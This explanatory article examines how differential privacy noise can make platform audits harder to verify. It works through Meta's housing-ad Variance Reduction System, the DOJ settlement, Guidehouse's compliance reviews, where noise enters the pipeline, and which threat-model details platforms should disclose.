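# How differential privacy can make platform audits harder to verify

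## What differential privacy and platform audits are, and where they conflict

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for statistics that come from personal data. Before releasing a figure, the organization that holds the data adds enough random noise that the released figure would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. Apple, LinkedIn, Meta and the US Census Bureau have since adopted it.

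In a platform audit, someone outside the platform checks how its systems behave or whether its reported figures are right. An auditor might test whether a job ad reaches men more often than women, or whether a count the company gave a regulator is accurate.

Auditors mostly compare two figures for the same quantity and, if they differ, look for error, bias or manipulation. Noise complicates this because a platform that adds it honestly will also report figures that differ from the auditor's. How much the auditor can still learn depends on what the platform discloses about the noise, and differential privacy allows the platform to disclose nearly everything about it.

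### The guarantee and the noise

Suppose a platform showed an ad 40 times to women in one town and wants to release that number. Call the data D, and let D′ be the same data minus one impression (one display of the ad to one user), so that the true count is 39. A randomized procedure M for releasing the count is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, taken in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

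Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from M's random choices and do not depend on any assumption about the data or about what a reader of the output already knows.

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. If δ is zero and ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no output is more than 1.65 times as likely with the extra impression as without it. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.11, and with ε = 5 it is 148, which is a weak guarantee. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the updated version of the 2006 paper, treats epsilon as a policy choice. Sensitivity, the most that one protected unit can change the figure, follows from the calculation. For a count of impressions, it is 1 if the platform protects each impression, and 5 if it protects each person and one person can see the ad up to five times.

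The standard way to meet the guarantee is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. Its density at a value y is proportional to exp(−ε|y|/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, which here is 1/0.5 = 2. The noise has an average size of 2 and lands more than 6 away from zero about 5% of the time, so a released count of 43 would be ordinary if the true count were 40. The released count is 3 away from 40 and 4 away from 39, and that difference of 1 changes the density by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the most the guarantee allows.

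A smaller epsilon means more noise. At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the count is off by more than 30 about 5% of the time. Occasionally it comes out negative, which *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) mentions among the things that confuse non-experts. The size of the noise does not depend on the size of the count, so an error of 30 ruins a count of 40 but hardly matters to a count of 40,000.

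Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outputs that break the epsilon limit. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that picked one person at random out of n and printed that person's whole record could satisfy the definition with δ of about 1/n. Publishers need a nonzero δ to use Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. One common formula, valid for ε below 1, sets its standard deviation at (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). For the count of 40, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, that gives 9.7, against 2.8 for the Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is worse for a single count but better when a publisher releases many figures about the same people, because the amount it needs then grows more slowly.

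Repeated releases also weaken privacy. If the platform released the same count ten times with fresh noise each time, a reader could average the answers and get close to 40. The epsilons add up, so ten releases at 0.5 together have an epsilon of 5, which is a weaker guarantee. An auditor who doubts a noisy figure therefore cannot keep asking for it again until the noise averages out.

### What has to stay secret

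Suppose the platform releases a count of 43 and discloses that the noise was +3. Anyone can subtract to get the true count, 40. The platform therefore has to keep the value of the noise, called the draw, secret from everyone the privacy guarantee is meant to hold against.

Tsao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Trust but Verify*, encountered this problem while designing a way for a city to query a ride-hailing company's trip records. Letting the city supply the random bits would stop the company from picking convenient noise, but the city could then work out the noise from the bits and recover the exact answer, which would destroy the privacy. Cryptographic proofs can avoid this problem.

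None of this applies to the method for generating the noise. The platform can announce that it uses Laplace noise with sensitivity 1 and ε = 0.5 without weakening the guarantee, because the inequality holds even if the reader knows M in full. A reader who knows M and sees 43 can tell that the noise was probably no more than 6 either way, but still has almost no basis for preferring 40 to 39 as the true value.

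Gong (2020), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, counts this openness as a major advantage over older methods of protecting official statistics. Through the 2010 census, the Census Bureau relied largely on suppressing tables and swapping data between records. Publishers that swap data usually withhold the share of records they swapped, and often which attributes they swapped. For the 2020 census, the Bureau published its algorithm and code.

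Withholding details of how noise was added to data also causes errors in analysis. Gong considers an analyst who fits a straight line to privatized data without knowing these details. Even with unlimited data, the estimated slope would settle at the true slope multiplied by V/(V + σ²), where V is the variance of the true x-values and σ² is the variance of the noise added to them. In Gong's simulated example, V is 10 and the Laplace noise has a scale of 4, which makes σ² equal to 32, so a true slope of 4 would shrink to about 0.95. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can correct for this error, which is otherwise hard to avoid.

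Publishing a mechanism is safe only if its design does not depend on the data. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) gives the extreme case of a mechanism that always outputs the true dataset, so that describing the mechanism reveals the data. A platform that set its noise scale from the largest count in its data would have a milder version of the same problem. Publishing the code also does not always make the output distribution clear. Statistical agencies often adjust noisy figures afterwards, for instance so that subtotals add up. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) warns that adjusting by optimization usually leaves the probabilities of the final outputs unclear, even when the algorithm is public.

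Still, specialists broadly expect publishers to disclose their parameters. In 2019, Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan called for a public "Epsilon Registry" of deployments. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes the effort that followed, and OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project, now hosts such a registry. NIST, the US standards agency, has acknowledged that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. It issued the final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organizations judge vendors' claims.

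### What auditors can see and compare

Audits differ mainly in how much the auditor can see. The three types to distinguish when checking noisy figures are black-box tests, reviews of aggregates that the platform supplies, and audits with privileged access to internal data.

In a black-box test, the auditor uses only what an ordinary user or advertiser can do and see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the same test still works when the developer changes the system's internals. Imana, Shen and colleagues used this kind of test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system for reducing demographic skew in housing ads and one without it, and compared who saw each. An auditor can also compare the people an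 ad reached with the people it was aimed at. But the figures come from the platform's reports to advertisers and cover only the ads the auditor paid for, so the auditor can't use them to calculate a company-wide percentage.

A reviewer of aggregates receives totals from the platform and recalculates the figures derived from them. The consultancy Guidehouse does this for Meta's housing ads under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. It can check Meta's percentages against Meta's totals and the settlement's targets. It cannot check the totals against what happened, because it runs no test ads and, as Imana and colleagues point out, has no access to Meta's internal data. Such a review would reveal an arithmetic mistake, but probably not a wrong total from which the percentages were correctly calculated.

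Privileged access means access to the records, the code or both. An auditor with the records can compare the released figure with the true one. If the platform has only added noise to the figure, the difference is that noise. The platform must be willing to trust this auditor with the private data. An auditor with only the code can confirm how the noise is generated but cannot confirm any particular figure.

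Auditors rarely get privileged access, and the access they do get may be limited. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe in *Access Denied* that organizations grant data access mostly on their own terms. They simulated audits of two models, one that predicts reoffending and one that predicts healthcare coverage, in which the auditor checked only whether outcomes differed between demographic groups. Even in this task, which is among the simplest quantitative audits, removing information from the individual records or anonymizing them could sharply increase the auditor's errors.

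Limited access also makes disputes over an audit's methods more likely. When the news organization ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, its developer and some academics disputed the analysis. Zaccour and colleagues attribute such disputes largely to auditors' poor access. The COMPAS dispute didn't involve privacy noise, and adding noise gives the parties to an audit another thing to dispute.

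### Two kinds of plausible deniability

Plausible deniability is the ability to offer an innocent explanation that others cannot disprove. Privacy researchers usually use the term as praise. The classic example is randomized response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. A 2020 tutorial for the US National Bureau of Economic Research presents the technique as differential privacy, four decades before the concept was introduced.

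An interviewer asks people whether they have ever engaged in insider trading. Each respondent first spins an arrow that only they can see, then answers truthfully if it lands on "true" and lies otherwise. If the arrow lands on "true" three times in four, someone who has traded on inside information says yes with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for someone who has not. A "yes" is therefore only weak evidence that the respondent has done so. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so the method is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

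The survey can still be used to estimate how many respondents are guilty. If a share p of them are guilty, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 300 out of 1,000 answers are yes, the estimated guilty share is about 10%.

This deniability does not harm the interviewer, who knows the spinner's odds and corrects for them. A respondent who ignores the arrow can change the total by at most one answer. But a platform that adds noise centrally can alter the whole total and attribute the change to chance, because it holds the true figures and only it sees the noise it draws. If the platform also keeps epsilon secret, the auditor does not know the odds and cannot calculate how unlikely that explanation is.

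### The claim

Dwork and colleagues assumed a trusted server and an adversary who reads its answers. Their guarantee limits what readers can learn but does not require the server to answer correctly. A server that ignored its data and answered 100 to every question would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. Cummings and colleagues list whether to trust a central server among the questions to settle before deploying differential privacy. An auditor cannot take the server's honesty for granted.

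Tsao and colleagues gave an early example of what an untrustworthy server could do. Citizens vote on whether their city should expand its railways or its roads, and a ride-hailing company, which would gain from better roads, reports the tally with Laplace noise. The company chooses a noise value that gives roads a majority instead of drawing one at random. In *TAP*, a design for data services whose users can verify the results, Reijsbergen, Maw and colleagues (2022) added that Laplace noise has no upper limit, so a malicious server could use it to justify any value. In the example of the 40 impressions, noise of more than 20 would occur about once in 22,000 draws, which makes it an unlikely explanation but still a possible one.

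In *Interactive Proofs For Differentially Private Counting* (2023), first posted as *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022), Biswas and Cormode make the general argument that a dishonest publisher can manipulate its results and use the randomness as a "convenient smokescreen". Revealing the noise would defeat its purpose, so it may be impossible to disprove the publisher's excuse. They imagine a vote on pizza toppings in which a corrupt server knows how some people will vote. The server leaves out their ballots, or biases the result toward pineapple in some other way, and blames any discrepancy on the noise. A publisher can therefore cheat as easily by altering the data and adding honestly generated noise as by manipulating the noise itself.

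Imana and colleagues apply the claim to Meta, which they say adds noise at several points in its housing-ad system without clearly stating its threat model, meaning who might attack the data, what they could know and whom the system trusts. They say Meta also doesn't disclose epsilon, either in its documentation of the system or to the reviewer, Guidehouse. In their view, this allows for "a layer of plausible deniability". If outside researchers find that ads reach one group more than another, Meta could attribute the finding to noise rather than to bias in delivery. Meta could give the same explanation if Guidehouse ran its own test ads and got figures that did not match Meta's.

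Biswas and Cormode assume a publisher that cheats. Imana and colleagues do not accuse Meta of tampering with its noise, and their version of the claim holds even without tampering, as long as an outsider who finds a discrepancy cannot tell whether noise produced it.

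## Tracing where the noise enters: Meta's housing-ad system

Noise can explain a discrepancy only if it affected one of the two figures. To check, an auditor can trace the platform's published percentage back to the individual events behind it, marking every step that is random or loses information. For Meta's housing ads, most of these steps are publicly documented, mainly in the 2022 settlement, a paper by Meta's engineers and the reports of the reviewer, Guidehouse.

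### What Meta had to measure

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that the way it targeted and delivered housing ads violated the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to build a Variance Reduction System, which would make the mix of sex and estimated race among people who saw a housing ad closer to the mix among those eligible to see it.

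The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time, so someone who saw 1,000 ads has ten times the weight of someone who saw 100. Adding up these weights gives each group's eligible share. A group's delivered share is its share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. For each ad,

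delivery variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

where the sum runs over the groups. Meta calculates this once for sex, with two groups, and once for estimated race, with four: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

Suppose the eligible shares for the four race groups are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the delivered shares are 68%, 17%, 10% and 5%. The differences are 8, 3, 5 and 0 points. They add up to 16, and the delivery variance is half of that, or 8%. Moving 8% of the impressions from white users to Hispanic and African American users would make the shares match.

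Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose delivery variance is no higher than a threshold of 5% or 10%, so the ad in the example would pass at 10% and fail at 5%. The settlement left the targets to later negotiation. In January 2023 the Justice Department (2023) sent the court the agreed targets, which rose in three steps that year and then stayed level. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, race coverage at the 10% threshold had to reach 72.2% by the end of April, 76.1% by the end of August and 81.0% by the end of December. Because coverage counts ads rather than people, an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million, as Imana and colleagues point out.

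### From an impression to a reported percentage

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers count impressions. Guidehouse's fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024 and gives the fullest account of how the counts become compliance figures. The following path for estimated race combines the two accounts.

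| Step | What Meta does | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draws up to 6,000 eligible users per ad per day | Random |
| Estimating race | Assigns users to groups by surname and area, with a 50% threshold | Loses information, makes errors |
| Leaving out unknowns | Drops impressions it cannot assign to a group | Loses information |
| Adding noise | Adds random noise to each batch of impressions | Random |
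| Rolling over | Moves the impressions of very small days to the next day | Loses information about dates |
| Clamping | Replaces negative counts with zero | Pushes small counts up |
| Totaling | Sends the reviewer one row of totals per ad | Loses users and days |

Only one of these steps adds privacy noise, but an auditor who overlooks the others could easily blame the noise for a gap that another step caused.

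**Sampling.** In a simple random sample of 6,000 users, a group's share would usually fall within about 1.3 percentage points of its share in the full audience. Weighting the users by how many ads they saw makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Guidehouse considered any sample of more than 385 users large enough, because that keeps the margin of error to 5 points. This seems a loose standard when one of the thresholds for delivery variance is 5%. The loose standard mattered little in practice, since about 99.5% of ads had more than 385 sampled users on every day they ran. Guidehouse also tested the sampling on synthetic users and ads. Using Meta's samples instead of the full audience lowered coverage at the 5% threshold by about 0.6 points for both sex and race, and hardly changed it at 10%. If anything, sampling made Meta look slightly worse in that test. But nobody can repeat the sampling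 for a real ad, because Meta does not store the full eligible audience.

**Estimating race.** Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group from their surname and area of residence. Meta turns these probabilities into a single label using a 50% threshold, so someone with a 55% probability of being Hispanic counts as Hispanic, and the uncertainty is lost from the data. Guidehouse calculated coverage on its synthetic ads with thresholds of 50% and 60%, without privacy noise. With the higher threshold, race coverage fell from 53.5% to 52.2% at the 5% limit on delivery variance and rose from 78.1% to 80.5% at the 10% limit. An auditor who chose 60%, which is also within the range Guidehouse considers good practice, could thus disagree with Meta by about two points even without privacy noise.

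**Leaving out unknowns.** Meta does not estimate race for users whose area it cannot determine or whose area has fewer than 100 adults, or for an ad audience of fewer than ten people. Their impressions are left out of the race figures but can still count toward the sex figures. The sex figures leave out users who have not given their sex as male or female, so the same ad can have a different total for each. For 1.67% of ads, the actual impressions counted by sex and by race differed by more than 20%. As a worst case, Guidehouse counted every ad with such a gap, in either its actual or its eligible impressions, as a failure and recalculated coverage. Coverage fell most for race, at the 10% threshold for ads with at least 300 impressions, from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

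Timmaraju and colleagues describe a process that collects impressions until a batch reaches a set size, k. A separate tool estimates race for the batch and returns a total for each group with noise added. The system adds these totals to the ad's running count, which therefore contains the noise from every batch so far. If the noise draws are independent and equally large on average, the typical size of the accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of batches. For an ad with 1,000 impressions, batches of 50 would give noise about 4.5 times as large as a single draw, and batches of 10 would give noise 10 times as large. An auditor needs to know k as well as epsilon.

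According to Guidehouse, Meta processes the compliance figures daily, but if an ad has too few users and impressions on one day, Meta carries the impressions over to the next day and estimates race then. An auditor comparing daily figures would find gaps on both days unrelated to the noise. These gaps should cancel out over the life of the ad, unless impressions are still being carried over when it stops running.

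Noise can push a small count below zero, and Meta then replaces it with zero, a step called clamping. Suppose an ad had two impressions in one group and the noise is equally likely to be +5 or −5. The noisy count is 7 or −3, which averages to the correct value of 2. After clamping, it is 7 or 0, which averages to 3.5. The ad has often underserved groups with very few impressions, so raising their counts tends to make delivery look more balanced. Guidehouse acknowledges that clamping can lower delivery variance and raise coverage when many ads have low counts. It considers clamping reasonable because an impression count cannot be negative and the technical literature recommends the practice. Both reasons are fair, but they don't establish how large the effect was on Meta's real ads.

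**Totaling.** The reviewer, Guidehouse, receives a table that lists, for each ad, a start and end date, the eligible and actual impressions for each group, and Meta's own calculation of delivery variance. Meta replaces each ad's ID with a hash, a scrambled code, so if Guidehouse bought a test ad, it would probably need Meta's help to find that ad's row.

### Noise that steers the ads

The noisy counts also affect who sees the ad. Meta fills each ad slot through an auction. As Timmaraju and colleagues describe, an ad's total bid is the advertiser's bid plus a quality score, and the Variance Reduction System multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win.

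A machine-learning controller chooses whether to adjust the bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user, which Meta builds without data on sex or race, and the direction of the ad's current imbalance for each group. If the ad has underserved the user's group, the controller should raise the bid. Meta uses one controller for sex and another for race, and leaves the bid unchanged if they disagree. The version that performed better lowers the bid where the system would otherwise have left it unchanged. During a two-week test, this version cut the share of ads above the 10% threshold by 76% for sex and 54% for race, compared with ads outside the system.

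Noise affects the controller both in training and in operation. Meta trained it to maximize a reward calculated from noisy counts. When the controller runs, the imbalance it receives also comes from noisy counts, which the system refreshes only after every k impressions.

Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 20% Hispanic, and 21% of its impressions so far have gone to Hispanic users. If noise makes that 21% look like 19%, the controller will push the Hispanic share of impressions up when it should push it down. Since the controller receives only the direction of the imbalance, noise causes an error only when it reverses that direction. This should happen mostly when the ad is already close to balance or has had few impressions. For an ad with many impressions and a large skew, the noise would have to be very large to reverse the direction.

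Imana and colleagues' warning about plausible deniability covers noise in both the control loop and the reported figures, but the two give Meta different excuses. In the control loop, measured delivery changes the bids and the bids change delivery, so noise can cause more men to see an ad. An outside tester who detects this skew has found a real difference in delivery, which counts toward delivery variance whatever caused it. Meta could say only that the skew was accidental. Repeated tests can check that claim, because accidental skews should go in both directions, unlike a bias.

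Noise that Meta adds only to the report doesn't change which ads people see. It can make a tester's figure differ from the one Meta gave the reviewer, but it can't be the reason the tester's ad reached more men than women. An auditor who is told that a discrepancy "could be noise" should therefore ask whether Meta means noise in the report or noise that affects ad delivery.

The report can also hide skew if it uses the same noisy counts that steered the bids. Imagine two groups with equal eligible shares and an ad with 1,000 impressions, 480 to group A and 520 to group B. Suppose the accumulated noise has added 40 to A's count and nothing to B's. The controller works from counts of 520 and 520, so it makes no correction. The true delivery variance is 2%, but if Meta reports the same noisy counts, the reported variance is zero. If Meta instead added fresh noise to the true counts for the report,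 the skew might show up.

The public documents do not make clear which of these Meta does. Imana and colleagues describe the noise in the report as an additional step, and Guidehouse's daily process does not quite match the batches in the engineers' paper. Both details suggest that the draws are separate. An auditor should still ask, because the answer determines whether the noise could make the system look better than it is.

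### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse used Meta's totals for each ad to calculate the delivery variance and then coverage, and compared the result with Meta's. The table gives the results for May to August 2024, from the October 30, 2024 version of the fifth report, which Guidehouse updated in December.

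| Ads | Measure | Delivery variance | Target | Meta | Guidehouse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | ≤10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | ≤5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | ≤10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | ≤5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
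| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | ≤10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | ≤5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | ≤10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | ≤5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 0.0% |

Meta met every target. In the first report, covering early 2023, Guidehouse calculated race coverage of 77.2% for the larger ads at the 10% threshold, so coverage had since risen by about eight points. Meta's and Guidehouse's calculations differed by 0.0% in that report too.

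A difference of zero shows that Meta applied the agreed formula correctly to the totals it supplied, and that those totals meet the targets. It is almost no evidence about the noise, because both calculations start from the same totals, after Meta has added the noise. The results would match with any epsilon, even if Meta had chosen the noise in its own favor. For the same reason, Meta could not have blamed noise for a difference between the two results, which would have come from an arithmetic error or different methods.

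The previous report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for January to April 2024, also found a difference of 0.0% on every measure, even though the underlying data had two problems. Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also tagged with another special category, such as credit or employment, and a software fault had made some samples of eligible users too small in the first half of January. Neither problem could affect the comparison, because Guidehouse was recalculating from data that already contained both. Guidehouse estimated their effect and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

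Meta discovered the sampling fault while looking into results from Guidehouse's other check, which used synthetic data. For the fifth report, Guidehouse created 10 million users, each with a surname, an area and a sex, and 10,000 housing ads that ran over ten days. Because Guidehouse had made the data, it knew the correct answers before any noise was added. Meta ran the data through its sampling, race estimation and totaling, and Guidehouse did the same with its own code. The average daily totals for each race group differed by at most about 0.02%. Meta ran the noisy race estimation 30 times, which gives some idea of how far noise can move the results.

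This test is much better evidence about Meta's method than the zero is. It could reveal a mistake in the race estimation or a faulty sampler, and it did. But Meta knew which data were the test, and Guidehouse had to trust that Meta processed them the same way as real ads. The test also covered only the measurement, not the controller or the auction, so it doesn't show how noise in the control loop affects who sees real ads.

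Guidehouse says it used synthetic data because data on individual impressions from the reporting period were "not available". But the settlement required Meta to provide whatever information was necessary to verify compliance. It also let the reviewer request more, and disputes could go to the court. A reviewer who considered Meta's raw internal records necessary could have requested them, though Meta could insist on confidentiality. This might not have helped with records Meta no longer kept.

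### Who knows the noise settings

Imana and colleagues say Meta did not disclose epsilon or k in its documentation or to the reviewer. Guidehouse says in its fifth report that an agreement dated January 6, 2023 defines the differential privacy parameters. These statements conflict if those parameters include epsilon and k.

Imana and colleagues worked from public documents, so their statement about what the reviewer received seems to be an inference. Guidehouse evidently had a copy of the agreement, because it cites the agreement for many details, including the four race groups and the sampling method. Most likely, Guidehouse and the Justice Department knew at least some of the settings and the public did not. "Parameters" is vague, however, and could mean epsilon, k, the minimum size of a day's audience, or all of these.

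The agreement does not appear to be public. Guidehouse links to the settlement and to Meta's white papers but cites the agreement without a link. The Justice Department's letter to the court, filed three days later, gives the coverage targets and the method for measuring delivery variance. It mentions privacy protections but gives no epsilon. Timmaraju and colleagues state that the sensitivity is 1 and give the standard formula for Gaussian noise, but they do not fill in the numbers. Imana and colleagues are therefore right about what outsiders can find out, though they may be wrong about the reviewer.

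It is also unclear which figures contain noise. Guidehouse consistently describes the noise as part of the race estimation, and its noise test covers only race. If so, the sex figures it received had no privacy noise, so noise could not explain a discrepancy in them. But Timmaraju and colleagues say they add noise to impression counts broken down by users' subgroups, and they give both sex and race as examples of the attributes the system handles. The settlement also mentions privacy protections for both. These accounts would be consistent if Meta adds noise to the sex counts it uses to adjust bids but not to those in the report, though this is a guess until Meta confirms it.

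### After the fifth report

The settlement called for a compliance report every four months until it expired on June 27, 2026. Guidehouse's fifth report covers the period up to August 2024, so five more full periods should have followed. In December 2025, the Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated that January, still listed only five reports, though at least three more would normally have come out by then. No public evidence shows whether the department stopped posting the reports or the reviews themselves stopped.

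It is also unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Meta had to run it and submit to review only for the term of the settlement, and there is no sign of an extension. The company had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, which suggests that it might keep the system running without a court order. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that Meta's help page on special ad categories still covered housing ads in September 2026. But Meta restricted the targeting of such ads before the Variance Reduction System existed, so the page does not show that the system is still in use. Guidehouse's results use data from August 2024 or earlier, so they may not describe Meta's ads today.

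### Noise at two points in cross-media measurement

Tracing the noise is just as useful when several companies contribute to one figure. Suppose an advertiser runs a campaign on a social network and a streaming service, and a measurement company adds up the impressions. The social network and the streaming service each add noise with a standard deviation of 300 to their count before sending it. The measurement company then adds noise with a standard deviation of 400 to the total, and discloses only the noise it added itself.

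An auditor with access to both publishers' logs finds that the reported total is 1,200 too high. That is three standard deviations of the disclosed noise, which looks suspicious. But the standard deviations of independent noise sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √(300² + 300² + 400²), or about 583. The gap is then only about two standard deviations, which noise alone would produce from time to time. The noise doesn't affect who sees the campaign unless the advertiser uses the total to decide where to spend next.

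## What the platform has to state: the threat model

Outsiders do not know how much noise Meta added or what attack it was meant to prevent. Unless a platform explains the attack, an auditor cannot judge whether the noise was necessary. That explanation belongs in a threat model, and a platform under audit needs two, one for privacy and one for integrity.

### Privacy and integrity

A privacy threat model covers who might learn what about whom. For example, one of the reviewer's employees might work out from a table of totals that a neighbor saw a certain ad. An integrity threat model covers who might falsify the figures, and how. For example, a manager at the platform might leave out the ads with the worst skew, or an engineer might redraw the noise until the result meets the target.

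Ordinary differential privacy comes with a threat model only for privacy. In the 2023 draft of their guidelines for NIST, Near and colleagues describe three parties: the people in the data, the curator who collects it and the consumers who receive the results. In central differential privacy, the version researchers use most, the curator is trusted and the consumers are not. The curator holds the exact data and adds noise to the results. The draft defines a trusted party as one that "will keep sensitive data safe and will not reveal it to others", so a curator could meet that definition and still publish false totals.

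The draft also calls it reasonable to assume that an organization publishing a fixed set of statistics will make an honest attempt to implement differential privacy. That assumption is fair when the concern is what readers might learn, but not in an audit of the curator's own figures.

Stronger privacy does not prevent a company from altering the results. In local differential privacy, which Apple uses to estimate the popularity of emojis, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, so the company never sees the true data. The company could still discard some of the noisy answers or change the total. An auditor who hears that a system "does not require trust in the company" should ask what the company no longer has to be trusted to do.

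An integrity threat model should list who can change each step between the event log and the published figure, and what evidence a change would leave. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require certification that the platform applied differential privacy correctly. This would address an engineer who redraws the noise, but not a manager who leaves out ads.

### What to disclose

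| What the platform should state | What the auditor cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| The adversary and what it may already know | Whether the noise is necessary and sufficient |
| Who receives each figure | Whether the auditor could have had exact figures |
| The protected fact | Whether this figure needs noise at all |
| The unit of privacy, and any cap on events per person | The sensitivity, and whether the cap removed real events |
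| Epsilon, delta and the scale of the noise for each release | How large a gap the noise can explain |
| Total epsilon across releases | Whether two figures share the same noise |
| Every point where noise enters | Which figures the noise could have changed |
| Processing after the noise | Whether errors lean in one direction |
| Figures left exact | Which gaps noise cannot excuse |

How much the exact figures reveal depends on what the adversary already knows, so the platform has to describe that knowledge even though the differential privacy guarantee holds regardless of it. For instance, an advertiser who uploads a list of named people as an ad's audience knows far more about the viewers than a member of the public does.

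It matters who receives the figures because a platform can give different recipients different versions. A reviewer, unlike the public, can sign a confidentiality agreement, so a platform might publish noisy counts and give the reviewer exact ones. If it gives the reviewer noisy counts too, it should explain why the agreement is not enough.

The same noise can give a stronger or weaker guarantee depending on which fact it protects. Suppose the platform adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2 to each group's count, which gives ε = 0.5 for whether one impression took place. Now suppose everyone knows that Ana saw the ad once, and the secret is her estimated race. Changing her label from Hispanic to white lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Each change can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^0.5, so ε for her label is 1.

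### One impression or one person

Near and colleagues suggest in their draft that the unit of privacy is in many ways more important to real-world privacy than epsilon. Suppose a platform protects each impression at ε = 0.5, and Ana saw the ad 20 times. Removing her from the data means removing 20 impressions, and each removal can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^0.5. Together they can multiply it by up to e^10, or about 22,000. Ana's worst-case guarantee is therefore ε = 10, which is very weak.

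This worst case can easily happen. Suppose the true count is 40 impressions, 20 of them Ana's. The platform adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2 and releases 43. The released count is 3 away from 40 and 23 away from 20, so it is e^10 times as likely with Ana in the data as without her. Anyone who knows that the other viewers account for 20 impressions can be almost certain that she saw the ad.

To give Ana herself ε = 0.5, the platform could cap each person's impressions at 20. The sensitivity would then be 20 and the noise scale 40. Noise of at least 100 occurs about 8% of the time at a scale of 40 but practically never at a scale of 2, so an auditor who knows only that ε = 0.5 cannot tell whether noise could explain a gap of 100. The cap also lowers the count if anyone saw the ad more than 20 times, and the auditor should not mistake that for noise.

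With Gaussian noise, delta (δ) grows as well. If the platform protects each impression at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the general rule for groups of impressions gives Ana ε = 10 and δ of about 0.34, which is no real protection. But the general rule gives only an upper limit on δ. An exact calculation from the noise's standard deviation, 9.7, gives δ of about 0.00002 at the same ε. This calculation is possible only if the platform discloses the standard deviation.

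Some platforms choose a unit in between, such as one person's activity in a day. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* (Desfontaines, 2021) includes a deployment that releases six metrics at ε = 0.44 each, or 2.64 per person per day. Someone who appears in the data every day for 30 days has a worst-case total ε of about 79. A daily limit protects what a person did on one day but not a habit. Cummings and colleagues point out that some uses call for guarantees for several units at once, and a platform can state the ε for each.

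Meta's privacy unit appears to be a single impression. Timmaraju and colleagues give a sensitivity of 1, which would be too low if the unit were a person, since a person can see the same ad repeatedly. Meta's guarantee for a person therefore gets weaker each time they see another housing ad or the same one again.

### Adding up the releases

The same noise can be reported with very different values of ε, depending on the choice of δ. Near and colleagues' draft gives an example from zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that measures privacy with the parameter ρ (rho). A guarantee of ρ = 0.1 converts to ε = 1.45 if δ is 0.01, and to ε = 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. If the platform adds Gaussian noise to a count with sensitivity 1, both values of ε correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.2. The draft recommends reporting the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion.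 An auditor can avoid the problem by asking for the type of noise and its scale.

It is unclear from Meta's public documents whether the report to the reviewer uses the same noisy counts that steered the bids. An auditor could tell if they knew the total epsilon and how Meta added it up. Suppose the counts for steering the bids have an epsilon of 0.5 per impression. If Meta draws fresh noise for the report, also at 0.5, the total for each impression is 1. If it reuses the noisy counts, the total stays at 0.5, because calculations on figures that already contain noise cause no further privacy loss.

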